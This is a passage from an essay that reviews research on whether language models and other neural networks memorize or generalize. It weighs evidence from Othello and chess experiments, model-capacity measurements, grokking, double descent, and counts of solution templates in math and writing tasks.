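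Ruoss and colleagues are right that their results rule out memorization, if memorization means storing exact positions. But a new position can resemble thousands of old ones. Chess puzzles tend to repeat the same tactical ideas, such as a knight attacking the king and queen at once, and a player who has stored these patterns could recognize them in a new position.

### Othello without one of its openings

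Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, removed a large part of the game Othello from the training data. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colors of the discs on the board, which can change many times during a game.

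Othello-GPT is a small GPT model trained on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Its training data listed only the squares played in each game, with no information about the board or the rules. In new games, its most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

The 20 million training games could not have included every possible sequence of moves in Othello. There are about 25 million possible sequences of ten moves and 212 million of eleven, so the training games can contain less than a tenth of the eleven-move sequences. A game can last 60 moves, and by the middle of a random game the sequence almost certainly did not appear in training.

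Li and colleagues then ran a stricter test. They excluded every game that began with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. They trained the model again on 20 million of the remaining games, and the error rate rose only to 0.02%. If a quarter of the test games began with C5 and every mistake occurred in those games, the error rate there would be about 0.08%.

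Yetman cites this result as evidence against the lookup-table explanation and says the model had never seen many of the possible boards. That is true of the move sequences but less certain for the boards, because different sequences can lead to the same board, as Li and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The forum post *Large language models learn to represent the world* notes that more than three quarters of positions must still be reachable without the missing opening, but its author doubts that the share is anywhere near 99.98%.

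The overlap between boards wouldn't help an exact lookup table. The model's input is a list of moves, so it would have to work out which discs changed color after each move before it could look up the board. That is already most of the computation needed to find a legal move.

A better objection is that the missing games were the same kind of game as the ones that remained. The four openings are rotations or mirror images of one another, so every game that starts with C5 has a counterpart among the remaining games. The model had also seen C5 played later in other games. The test therefore shows that the model can handle new sequences under familiar rules, but not how it would do on an unusual board.

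The model also needed a lot of data. When Li and colleagues trained it on roughly 110,000 games between people instead, its error rate was 5.17%. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* reports that seven other language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, also learned to play, so the result isn't specific to one network.

### Chess positions unlike anything in ordinary play

The most direct evidence that models depend on familiar examples comes from a study that varied how familiar the positions were. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, gave general-purpose language models 500 positions of each of three kinds:

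- Familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players.
- Near positions came from ten random legal moves by each side, and none of them was in the database.
- Random positions had both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

The models received each position as a line of text and had to name the best move. Stockfish then measured how much the move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. The maximum loss was 1,000, which was also the penalty for an illegal move. Here are the average losses for the more recent models:

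| Model | Familiar | Near | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 51 | 493 | 846 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 12 | 72 | 299 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended reasoning | 35 | 434 | 830 |

Illegal moves followed the same pattern. Gemini's illegal-move rate rose from 0.2% in familiar positions to 8.2% in near ones and 51.6% in random ones, and Claude's rose from 2.2% to 17.0% and 72.0%. Leela Chess Zero, a specialized chess program, made no illegal moves. Even when Pleiss and colleagues excluded illegal moves, the GPT models with little or no reasoning played no better in random positions than a program that picks any legal move.

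Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their strongest evidence, since the rules are the same in every position. This is persuasive, but the rules are harder to apply in some positions than in others. In a normal opening, most sensible-looking moves are legal. In a random position, the player may already be in check and have only a few legal replies. In one of their examples, White had to get out of check, and neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-5 with minimal reasoning chose a move that did so. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that unfamiliar positions may also be harder to play well, and they didn't compare the models with human players.

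Part of Claude's result also reflects a limit on the length of its answers. In 200 of the 500 random positions, it started writing out its reasoning, contrary to the instructions, and reached the limit. Excluding those answers, 54.3% of its moves were illegal, still far above the 2.2% in familiar positions.

These results count against a reliable general procedure for chess, but they don't support exact lookup. There are so many ways to play ten random moves on each side that hardly any of the near positions can have been in the training text, yet Gemini found a legal move in 92% of them. It also found one in 48% of the random positions. The usual notation allows 1,968 moves, of which about 30 are legal in a typical position, so a move chosen at random from these would be legal less than 2% of the time. We would expect the gradual decline from near-match retrieval or from templates that fit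 some positions better than others, but a procedure that makes more mistakes on awkward boards could also produce it.

Pleiss and colleagues also suggest that written reasoning mainly amplifies memorization, because GPT-5's average loss was about 16 times higher in random positions than in familiar ones with minimal reasoning, and about 25 times higher with moderate reasoning. But the ratio rose mostly because the loss in familiar positions was already close to zero. Reasoning reduced the loss by about 40 in familiar positions and by nearly 550 in random ones. It therefore seems to help more where stored knowledge runs out, although GPT-5 still played badly there. Stronger models have since replaced all of those in the study, so the numbers may be out of date, though the pattern may still hold.

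A model trained only on chess followed the rules much better. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on most of the positions from Ruoss and colleagues. They removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same color. They then had the model play in such positions without restricting it to legal moves.

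All of the chess model's moves were legal in familiar positions, compared with 97.2% on boards with extra pieces and 97.6% on boards with two bishops on squares of the same color. The model fully solved 54.7% of puzzles from these unfamiliar categories and 58.8% of ordinary puzzles. This is hard to explain if the model needed a close match for the whole board. It could still be using patterns that cover only a few squares, because most of the board in these puzzles looks like ordinary chess.

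The most extreme boards had two to four white rooks and up to 15 white knights. The model still made legal moves 90.2% of the time, but its choice was among Stockfish's ten best moves only 13.8% of the time, compared with 94.2% in ordinary positions. Its knowledge of how the pieces move carried over to these boards much better than its ability to choose a good move.

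## Whether running out of memory makes a model generalize

People often add to the argument from size that a model learns general patterns because it has run out of room for individual examples. The argument doesn't depend on this claim. If a model answers more sums than it could store in a list, it isn't using a list, whatever the cause. The claim about cause is also much less certain, because networks with plenty of spare room often generalize too.

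### Growing amounts of web text

The best evidence that running out of capacity matters comes from Morris and colleagues. After measuring capacity with random strings, they trained the same kind of model on increasingly large sets of real text. The text came from FineWeb, a large set of web pages, which they cut into sequences of 64 tokens. Cutting the pages this short made 1% to 2% of the sequences identical, so they removed the duplicates.

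To separate memorization from generalization, Morris and colleagues compared each model with an "oracle", a stronger model trained on far more text. They measured how much of a sequence a model had memorized by how many fewer bits it took to encode the sequence with that model than with the oracle. For example, if a sequence takes 200 bits to encode with the oracle and 150 with the model, the model has memorized 50 bits. If it takes 220 with the model, the model has memorized none of it.

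As the collections grew, the total amount memorized rose until the models reached their capacity, then fell. Loss on unseen text rose as the collection approached the model's capacity and dropped quickly once the collection exceeded it. The drop in loss began at roughly 100,000 sequences, depending on model size. At 2.7 bits per token, that many sequences contain about 17 million bits, enough to fill a model with about 5 million parameters.

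Morris and colleagues also gave the models the first 32 tokens of a sequence and checked whether they completed the rest exactly. Models trained on very small collections completed every training sequence. Models trained on the largest collections had almost the same success rate on training sequences as on 10,000 sequences they had never seen. Some text is predictable enough to complete without having read it, so these models' successes were not evidence of memorization.

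Morris and colleagues mention a theory that loss drops because a model that can no longer store examples individually has to share information between them, which makes it generalize. The results fit the theory, but they don't isolate the effect of limited capacity. A larger dataset also contains more evidence about English, which should improve predictions even in a model with unlimited capacity. Measured memorization also falls partly because of the scoring method. As a small model spreads its capacity over more text, it does worse than the oracle on more sequences, and each of those counts as zero.

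Running out of memory is not enough by itself to make a model generalize. The models trained on random strings also ran out, but the strings had no pattern to learn, so the models stored what they could and failed on the rest.

In the abstract of the 2025 version, Morris and colleagues wrote that "grokking" begins when a model's capacity fills. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version, *How much can language models memorize?*, describes the same change without using the word. The later wording is clearer, because grokking normally refers to a single network that memorizes a fixed set of examples and generalizes only after much more training, whereas Morris and colleagues compared separate models trained on different amounts of text.

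### Double descent

The pattern in their test loss, which gets worse near capacity and then improves again, is called double descent. Traditional statistical theory predicted that as a model gets larger, its errors on new data fall while it learns real patterns, then rise as it starts fitting chance patterns in the training data. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, showed that the errors often fall a second time. In one experiment, they trained image classifiers of increasing width after giving 15% of the training images wrong labels. Errors on new images peaked at about the smallest width that let a network fit all of its training examples.

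Their explanation, which they call informal, is that a network of this size has effectively only one way to fit the data, so forcing it to fit the wrong labels spoils its answers to everything else. A larger network can fit the same data in many ways, and training tends to find one that fits the wrong labels and still works on new images.

In this experiment, Nakkiran and colleagues kept the data fixed, and errors fell a second time as they enlarged the network. Morris and colleagues instead kept the network fixed and enlarged the data. Performance was worst when the network's capacity closely matched the amount of data, and it improved when either was made larger than the other. The improvement Morris and colleagues saw therefore doesn't show that a model has to run short of capacity before it generalizes.

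*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that double descent occurs in simple linear models as well as neural networks, and that researchers first described it decades ago. It may not matter much for large language models. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, note that it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size, possibly because standard training methods prevent it. These models are also usually far from the point where it would occur. For example, the model with 8 billion parameters discussed earlier could store at most a percent or two of its training text.

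### Networks with room to spare

A well-known experiment had already shown that networks can generalize when they have enough room to memorize. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They then replaced all the labels with random ones and trained the same networks again. Here are the results without any of the usual measures against overfitting:

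| Network | Parameters | Real labels: accuracy on new images | Random labels: accuracy on training images | Random labels: accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Simple network with three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |

The random labels could only be memorized, and the networks memorized essentially all of them. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the labels carry about 166,000 bits, or around a tenth of a bit for each of Inception's parameters. Inception had just as much room when it trained on the real labels, and it still classified most new images correctly, so lack of space can't be the reason it generalized.

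The networks also differed greatly in how well they generalized, although all had enough capacity to store the labels. Something other than capacity must explain why Inception did so much better than the simple network. The usual measures against overfitting don't explain it, because adding weight decay, which penalizes large parameters, and randomly cropping the images raised Inception's accuracy only from 85.8% to 89.1%.

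Grokking is a more dramatic example, because the network visibly memorizes first. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, which uses only the numbers 0 to 96 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. With 7 in place of 97, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. The network saw half of the possible problems. It got nearly all of these right within 1,000 training steps, but showed very little sign of solving the other half until 100,000 steps. After nearly a million steps, it solved almost all of the other half too.

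The training answers take about 31,000 bits, and the network had about 400,000 parameters. It learned to divide after it had already memorized the answers, even though it was not short of space.

The same network didn't generalize on every task. When Power and colleagues replaced division with the formula *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, again modulo 97, it memorized the training answers but didn't learn the rule in the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of all the problems. Whether a network with spare capacity generalizes therefore depends on the task and the training.

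### The cost of memorizing

If the network already gets its training examples right, why does it change? Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that memorizing can be more expensive than computing even when there is room for it. With weight decay, training minimizes

prediction loss + (*α*/2)‖*θ*‖²,

where ‖*θ*‖² is the sum of the squares of all the parameters and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. Two mechanisms inside a network may both give the right training answers, but the penalty favors the one that needs smaller parameters to give them with the same confidence.

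Memorizing takes larger parameters with each new example, while a general procedure needs the same size however many examples there are. Varma and colleagues confirmed this with small transformers that learned addition modulo 113. Networks trained on random answers needed larger parameters as the number of examples grew, and networks that had learned to add did not. There should therefore be a critical number of examples above which the procedure needs smaller parameters than memorizing does. In grokking, the network memorizes first because that is quicker to learn, and the penalty on large parameters then gradually shifts it to the procedure.

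This theory predicts that grokking can also be reversed. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 sums until they got every one right, then continued training them on a small subset. When the subset was smaller than the critical size, the networks could no longer do most of the other sums. The number of parameters hadn't changed, but memorizing a few answers had become more efficient than adding.

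Varma and colleagues' theory resembles the idea that a model generalizes when it runs out of room, since both involve a threshold in the amount of data. But in their theory, the threshold is the training set size above which a general procedure needs smaller weights than memorization, which training favors. Networks that grok begin by memorizing training sets well above this critical size, so they still have room for more examples when they reach the threshold.

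Varma and colleagues suggest that this may help explain Zhang and colleagues' results, but they acknowledge that their account is incomplete because grokking also happens without weight decay. Power and colleagues used no weight decay in the division example above. Varma and colleagues suspect that the training method itself also tends to produce small parameters.

### Memorizing against the clock

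*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, by Song and Ye, tests directly whether capacity determines when a model memorizes first. They trained small two-layer transformers of many sizes on division modulo various prime numbers, using half of the problems for training. If *p* is the prime, they calculate that memorizing the training answers takes

*K* = ½ *p*(*p* − 1) log₂(*p* + 2) bits.

The 2 is there because the vocabulary also includes a division sign and an equals sign. For *p* = 113, *K* is about 43,000 bits.

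Song and Ye used Morris and colleagues' method to estimate capacity. They trained models of six sizes on random data and got 0.785 bits per parameter. This is much lower than Morris and colleagues' 3.5, but the training was different and included strong weight decay. At 0.785 bits per parameter, a model needs about 55,000 parameters to memorize the answers for 113.

Many models just above this size generalized without any delay, rather than memorizing first and generalizing later. For *p* = 107, a model with about 137,000 parameters had room to store the training answers nearly three times over, but in at least one of ten runs it was solving unseen problems by the time it had learned the training problems.

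Song and Ye explain this by comparing how long memorizing and generalizing take. They define memorization time as the number of passes over the data that a model needs to get 99% of an equally large set of random answers right. Generalization time is the number it needs to get 99% of the unseen division problems right. Memorization time depended mainly on *f*, the share of the model's estimated capacity that the data would fill, and roughly followed

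*T* = 12.07 *e*^(11.1*f*).

By this formula, a model takes about 37 passes to fill a tenth of its capacity, about 190 to fill a quarter, and about 3,100 to fill half. A model with twice the capacity it needs to memorize the answers can therefore learn to divide long before it could have memorized them. On this account, limited capacity matters because it slows memorization well before the model is full. Larger models memorize faster, so they are the ones that grok.

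The size at which the two times were equal closely tracked the size at which every run began to show a delay, with a rank correlation of 0.988 across ten primes. The actual size was typically about 32% smaller than predicted. The comparison also depends on how training accuracy was measured. It was recorded during each pass, with dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network, switched on. Measuring it after each pass with dropout off made memorization appear 2 to 14 times faster. This makes the exact crossing point less reliable but doesn't undermine the correlation.

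Song and Ye fitted formulas for memorization and generalization times using primes from 97 to 139, then extrapolated to larger primes. Larger primes have more problems to memorize, which slows memorization. Above a critical prime of about 168 (95% interval 149 to 193), the formulas predict that no model size would consistently memorize before generalizing. At 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tested showed a delay between the two in all ten runs. The largest models had about 10 million parameters. At 0.785 bits per parameter, they could hold the training answers for 197 more than 50 times over.

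The cutoff isn't sharp. Five of the models Song and Ye tested at 173, 181 and 191 showed a delay in every run, and one model at 197 showed a delay in eight of ten runs. When they trained on a smaller share of the problems at 197, consistent delays returned, as their account predicts.

Generalizing and memorizing compete in a similar way in diffusion models, the type behind many image generators. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes diffusion models trained on artificial data that follow a set of grammatical rules. With 16,384 examples, the model first produced new data that obeyed the rules and only later began copying its training examples. With 256 examples, it produced valid data only by copying. The time it took to start copying grew in proportion to the number of examples. Since the model trained on 16,384 examples began memorizing after it had generalized, running out of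 memory can't have caused it to generalize.

It isn't clear how far these results apply to large language models. Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that grokking occurs mostly on small, artificial tasks, and that attempts to find it in realistic settings have generally failed. But a few small networks are enough to refute the general claim that a model must run out of memory before it generalizes.

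### What spare storage can tell us

A model can't use a full table of answers if it lacks the storage for one, but having enough storage doesn't show that it uses one. A model with room for every sum of two five-digit numbers might still add them, so a critic who claims that it looks up the answers needs other evidence.

We also have to be careful about what counts as too little capacity. For several primes, the smallest models that learned to divide had slightly fewer parameters than Song and Ye estimate are needed to memorize the training answers. They take this as a sign that the models found something more compact than the data. That is plausible, but 0.785 bits per parameter is only what training achieved on random data. The limit set by these models' numerical precision is 32 bits per parameter, about 40 times higher. The stronger evidence is that the models solved problems that weren't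 in the training data, which they couldn't have done with only a table of the training answers.

A single network can also memorize and generalize at the same time. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained a small network on addition modulo a prime number after replacing 35% of the training answers with random ones. The network reproduced nearly all of the wrong answers and still got almost every unseen sum right. Some of its neurons had weights that formed regular waves, which networks of this kind can use to add. When Doshi and colleagues removed the neurons without this pattern, the network stopped reproducing the wrong answers but could still add. When they removed the neurons with the pattern, it could no longer add but still reproduced the wrong answers. With enough weight decay, the network first memorized the wrong answers, then later in training gave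 the correct sums for those problems instead.

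## Repeating the count for templates

A critic can accept every count so far and still say that models fill in stored templates. This could be true only if a model has room for all the templates it needs, so we have to count them. The number depends heavily on how much of a problem each template covers.

### Word strings and sentence frames

An early argument of this kind was about children rather than machines. In *Finitary Models of Language Users*, Miller and Chomsky (1963) considered a speaker who chooses each word from a table of what tends to follow every string of *k* words. They argued that *k* must be at least 15. In their example, a clause about renting a house puts the subject "people" 15 words before its verb "are". A speaker who had forgotten "people" wouldn't know to say "are" instead of "is".

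Even with a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 1,000¹⁵, or 10⁴⁵, strings of 15 words. Miller and Chomsky then considered a more plausible table, in which speakers might learn "sentence frames", or strings of grammatical categories such as article, noun and verb, rather than strings of particular words. They assumed about four categories could follow at any point, which leaves 4¹⁵, or about a billion, frames. They still thought no child could learn a billion values in a childhood of 10⁸ seconds.

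A sentence frame is a template with a slot for each word, so this second count is already a count of templates. It shrinks the table by a factor of 10³⁶. The remaining billion frames could be stored, but a child wouldn't have time to learn them. The 10⁸ seconds allowed for learning is only about three years, but a longer childhood wouldn't help much, because the child would need to hear each frame several times.

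Language models have far more data to learn from than a child does. For a billion frames, the 15 trillion training tokens mentioned earlier come to 15,000 per frame, and a model with 8 billion parameters has eight parameters per frame. A table of a billion frames is possible for the model, although a table of 10⁴⁵ word strings is as impossible for it as for the child.

*Formal grammar and information theory* (Pereira, 2000) showed that sharing information between entries can shrink a table much further. Pereira was answering an argument Chomsky made in 1957, before his argument about childhood. Chomsky pointed out that neither "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" nor the same words in reverse order had ever occurred in English. He concluded that any statistical model would treat the two as equally unlikely, although only the first is grammatical. Pereira replied that this follows only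 if the model gives zero probability to everything it hasn't seen.

His own model sorts words into hidden classes, which it learns from text. Each word suggests a class, and the class suggests the next word. The probability of word *x* followed by word *y* is

*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) Σ *p*(*y* | *c*) *p*(*c* | *x*),

where the sum runs over the classes *c*. For *V* words and *C* classes, this takes about 2*CV* numbers instead of *V*². With 40,000 common words and 16 classes, that is 1.3 million instead of 1.6 billion. Pereira trained a model with 16 classes on newspaper text, and it made the grammatical sentence about 200,000 times as probable as the reversed one.

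This answers Chomsky's point about unseen sentences. It doesn't solve the problem of "people" and "are", because the model looks back only one word.

### Ninety trillion solutions

A more recent count seems to rule out templates for a language model directly. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.1*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small GPT-2-type models from scratch on school math problems generated by a program. The group included Allen-Zhu and Li, who ran the experiments with invented people. Each problem lists facts in random order, for example that each film studio has 12 more school daypacks than two other quantities combined, and then asks for one of the quantities. The model writes out a solution, calculating one quantity at a time until it reaches the answer. All the arithmetic is modulo 23, which keeps the numbers small.

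A template in this study is a whole solution with the details removed. For a solution with 11 elephants and as many raccoons as elephants, the template keeps only the fact that one quantity has a given value and a second equals the first. It keeps the order of the steps, the operation in each step and which earlier results each step uses. It also keeps whether each quantity is described in the problem or is a total that the solver has to put together. It discards the names, the numbers, the choice of letters and any facts that the solution doesn't need.

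Ye and colleagues estimate that there are at least 7 billion templates for solutions with 15 operations and at least 90 trillion for solutions with 21. They used the birthday paradox, the fact that two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday. If there are *N* equally likely templates, a repeat becomes likely after about 1.2√*N* random problems. For 7 billion templates that is about 100,000 problems, and for 90 trillion it is about 11 million. If some templates are more common than others, repeats come sooner, so this method tends to underestimate the number of templates.

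The paper compares the 90 trillion templates with the roughly 100 million parameters of its model, and concludes that the model can't have memorized them. The comparison should be in bits, but the conclusion still holds. Writing out one of 90 trillion different templates takes about 46 bits on average, so the full list takes about 4,200 trillion bits. At 32 bits per parameter, the model's precision ceiling is 3.2 billion bits. The list of 7 billion templates would take about 230 billion bits, or 70 times the ceiling. That margin is less comfortable, because a table that needed only one bit per template would exceed the ceiling by only a factor of about two.

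The experiment also guards against retrieval of whole solutions in a way that doesn't depend on an estimate of capacity. A program turned each template into a number from 0 to 22. Ye and colleagues allowed problems with a number below 17 in training and kept the rest for testing. No test problem shared a template with a training problem, so a table of whole training solutions would not contain the solution to any test problem. The model still solved 99.3% of test problems with 15 operations. A second model, trained on harder problems, solved 99.5% of test problems with 21 operations. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right.

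The separation may be a little weaker than it sounds. When two steps don't depend on each other, a solution can do them in either order, and the two orders can have different templates, so one could be in the training data and the other in the test. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) argues more generally that a combination of operations is really unseen only if it gives a new relation between inputs and outputs. For instance, adding 2 and then 3 gives the same result as adding 1 and then 4, so a model that has learned one has in effect learned the other.

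Longer problems largely avoid this objection. The models in the table below trained on solutions with at most 21 operations:

| Model | Parameters in its layers | Solved with 21 operations | With 28 | With 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, width 768 | about 85 million | 99.5% | 96.0% | 84.3% |
| 20 layers, width 576 | about 80 million | 99.8% | 97.0% | 87.4% |
| 4 layers, width 1,920 | about 177 million | 71.7% | 46.3% | 27.3% |

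The four-layer model did much worse than the others, even though it has about twice as many parameters and so should be able to store about twice as many templates. In the biography experiments, by contrast, the number of layers had made little difference to how many facts a model stored. So these models' success seems to depend less on how much they can store than on how many operations they can carry out in sequence before each token.

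### One step at a time

None of this rules out shorter templates. A solution is a series of lines, each combining a few quantities given in the problem or computed in earlier lines. A system could store a template for a single line and fill it in repeatedly, which would let it solve problems whose overall template it had never seen, including problems longer than any in training.

We can estimate the number of shorter templates by assuming that each extra operation multiplies the number by 4.6. This gives about 9 billion templates with 15 operations and 80 trillion with 21, close to both of Ye and colleagues' estimates. The table uses their figures for the two longest kinds of template and this growth rate for the shorter ones.

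| Operations in one template | Templates | Bits to write them all out | Fits in 3.2 billion bits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 90 trillion | 4,200 trillion | no |
| 15 | 7 billion | 230 billion | no |
| 12 | 90 million | 2.4 billion | barely |
| 5 | 2,100 | 23,000 | yes |
| 1 | about 5 | about 10 | yes |
| General procedure (one rule, repeated as needed) | 1 | perhaps a few thousand | yes |

Every row also needs the results of adding, subtracting and multiplying modulo 23, which take about 7,200 bits as a table. The last row needs more bits than the one above it because it alone includes the rule for choosing and joining the steps.

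The count therefore rules out stored templates of about 13 operations or more. If the model could store only 3.5 bits per parameter, as in the experiments with random strings, the limit would be about ten operations. These figures are rough because nobody has counted the shorter templates, but no reasonable correction would rule out templates for one or two steps. Ye and colleagues concluded that their model had learned "some reasoning skill instead of memorizing solution templates", which they have shown for templates of whole solutions.

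Written intermediate steps make the critic's reply stronger. Once the model has written down that a quantity is 13, it can read that value from the text in a later step. A solution with 21 operations becomes a series of small tasks, each of which might fit a familiar pattern. One stored template can then serve a problem of almost any length, whereas in a single pass the model could reuse a one-step template only if its layers contained several copies of it.

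A template for one line shows how to combine two quantities, but the model still has to choose which two to combine next. The problems contain facts that the answer doesn't depend on, so a model that computed everything it could would write many unnecessary lines. On ordinary test problems, the models' correct solutions contained almost no unnecessary lines. Even when Ye and colleagues made the problems less like those in training by changing the question at the end, solutions averaged at most about 0.7 unnecessary operations.

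To write only the necessary lines, the model has to work out what the answer depends on, what those quantities depend on, and so on. It has to trace these dependencies through problems of many different shapes and lengths, so if a critic calls this one more template, it is hard to see how that template differs from a general procedure.

The procedure isn't perfectly reliable, though. If the 12-layer model made mistakes at the same rate per step at every length, its score would fall from 99.5% on problems with 21 operations to 99.2% on problems with 32. It actually fell to 84.3%. Planning probably gets harder as problems grow, and long problems can also contain more text than the model handled at once in training. Neither explanation requires the model to have stored long templates, but both are reasons not to describe it as simply running a program.

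### What swapping parts can achieve

People use "pattern matching" almost as loosely as "retrieval". *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines pattern matching precisely enough to prove something about its limits.

Suppose Anna's mother and Ben's aunt are the same person, but the model isn't told. It learns from its training data that Anna's mother was born in Leeds and that Ben's aunt was too. This is some evidence that it can swap one phrase for the other. If the data also include the employer of Anna's mother, the model can name the same employer for Ben's aunt. Chang and colleagues call two such fragments functionally equivalent if they give the same output in at least *k* shared contexts and never give different outputs. The *coverage* of a dataset is everything we can reach from its examples by swapping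 equivalent fragments. Pattern matching, on this definition, can't go beyond the coverage.

They trained models on tasks of the form

*t* = *f*₂(*f*₁(*x*₁, *x*₂), *x*₃).

In the example, *f*₁ turns "Anna" and "mother" into Carol, and *f*₂ turns Carol and "birthplace" into Leeds. The experiments used random functions and meaningless tokens, so the models had no other pattern to learn. With 50 different tokens, accuracy outside the coverage stayed at about 1 in 50, the rate expected from guessing. Inside the coverage, models learned an answer faster when more shared contexts supported it.

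Chang and colleagues then proved how much data this kind of learning takes. For *n* different tokens, a learner that relies only on pattern matching needs about *n*ᶜ training examples to handle every new combination of familiar parts, where

*c* = 2.5 − 0.5/*k*.

This ignores factors that grow very slowly. If two shared contexts are enough evidence, *c* is 2.25, and it approaches 2.5 if the learner needs many. The measured value was 2.26, and it stayed about the same as the models grew from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

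This limit comes from a lack of evidence about which fragments were equivalent, not a lack of storage. With 50 tokens, a list of all 125,000 possible inputs and their answers takes about 700,000 bits, and separate tables for *f*₁ and *f*₂ take only about 28,000. The smallest model had ample room for either, and adding parameters doesn't supply the missing evidence. The child in Miller and Chomsky's argument faced a similar shortage of evidence.

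Models needed less data when they learned to write the intermediate results. For tasks with three functions in a row, *c* fell from 2.58 to 1.76, so ten times as many tokens required about 58 times as much data instead of 380 times. With written steps, *c* was also nearly the same for chains of two, three and five functions. Chang and colleagues explain that writing breaks the chain into separate single steps. This fits the idea that a critic can explain long written solutions with very short templates.

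Pattern matching did much worse when the same part of the input mattered twice. In the question of whether Anna's mother is taller than Anna, for example, we can't replace "Anna's mother" with "Ben's aunt" without keeping track of Anna separately, so evidence from one question helps less with another. On tasks like this, a model reached 96% only after 36,000 passes over nearly all possible combinations. Writing out the intermediate results helped but didn't solve the problem. Chang and colleagues suggest this may be one reason language models have had trouble with complex planning.

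They also describe two ways to generalize beyond the coverage. A learner can use a property of an operation, such as *a* + *b* = *b* + *a*, or reuse one operation in several positions. The school method of addition reuses an operation by applying the same rule to every column, and a system that fills in one template for every line of a solution does the same. So under this definition, the critic's best reply to the count of solution templates describes more than pattern matching.

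The definition covers only inputs of a fixed length, so it doesn't directly classify a model that is trained on problems with 21 operations and solves problems with 32. A critic may also reject the definition as too narrow, but one who accepts repeated one-step templates still has to explain what is left of the claim that the model only matches patterns.

### New combinations of skills

Few uses of language have solutions that we can count as neatly as those of school math. Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) attempted something similar for ordinary writing in *Skill-Mix*. They collected 101 language skills, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as dueling. The test gives a model a few skills and a topic, chosen at random, and the model must write two or three sentences that use all of them. There are about 79 million combinations of five skills, or 7.9 billion including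 the topic.

GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, often succeeded with five skills. Yu and colleagues estimated that in at least a third of these successes, the combination of skills and topic had never appeared in its training text. With six skills, they estimated that this was true of more than half of GPT-4's correct answers. They found no similar evidence for any other model at the time.

Nobody outside OpenAI could search GPT-4's training text, so these figures depend on estimates of how rare the skills and topics are, and they are very sensitive to those estimates. Suppose the text has 100 billion short passages, the topic comes up in 1 passage in 20,000, and each skill in 1 in 100. If they all occur independently, the expected number of passages with the topic and all five skills is 0.0005, so the combination is almost certainly new. If each skill occurs in 1 passage in 10, the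 expected number is 50. Skills may also occur together more often than they would by chance, because a writer who uses one rhetorical device often uses others. Yu and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by making a second version of the test without 17 skills that turned out to be common on the web.

They describe the result as evidence that GPT-4 goes beyond a "stochastic parrot", which they define as a system that can't correctly use combinations it hasn't seen. Bender, Gebru and colleagues used the phrase slightly differently, for a system that can stitch familiar pieces together in a new order. A store of 101 templates, one for each skill, could in principle be used in all 7.9 billion tasks.

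Such a store would need a good way to combine its pieces, though. An answer has to show five skills in only a few sentences, so one sentence often has to show several. In an answer about dueling, GPT-4 compared an inevitable victory to a falling object, which used a metaphor and everyday physics at once. The test therefore gives some evidence against storing whole passages, and it suggests that the way the pieces are joined contributes a good deal to the answers. It doesn't show how the joining happens. Language models also graded the answers, and people checked only some of them.

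### Changing a familiar problem

If a model relies on templates, it should fail when we change a familiar problem enough that the old template no longer fits. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) argued that transformers solve multi-step problems by matching parts of the calculation to parts they saw in training. Math word problems are a natural place to test this because, as the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes, their logic is easy to separate from their wording and turn into reusable templates.

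GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 test, does this with grade-school problems, filling the templates with new names and numbers. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) reports that three open models were less accurate on problems of this kind than on the originals, by 4.6 percentage points for Qwen2.5, 0.7 for Llama 3.1 and 1.8 for Gemma 3. The new problems came from only 100 templates, so the exact sizes of these drops don't mean much.

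The scores show that the models weren't mainly recalling finished answers, since the numbers had changed. They aren't evidence against the use of templates, because new names and numbers fit the same slots. A large drop in scores wouldn't be conclusive either, because new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder.

Reversing a problem is a better test, because the steps have to change. Suppose Betty has half of the $100 she needs for a wallet, her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give her twice as much. The answer is that she still needs $5. In the reversed problem, the $5 is given and the parents' gift is the unknown. In *ReverseMath*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) produced reversed problems automatically and gave them to 20 open models.

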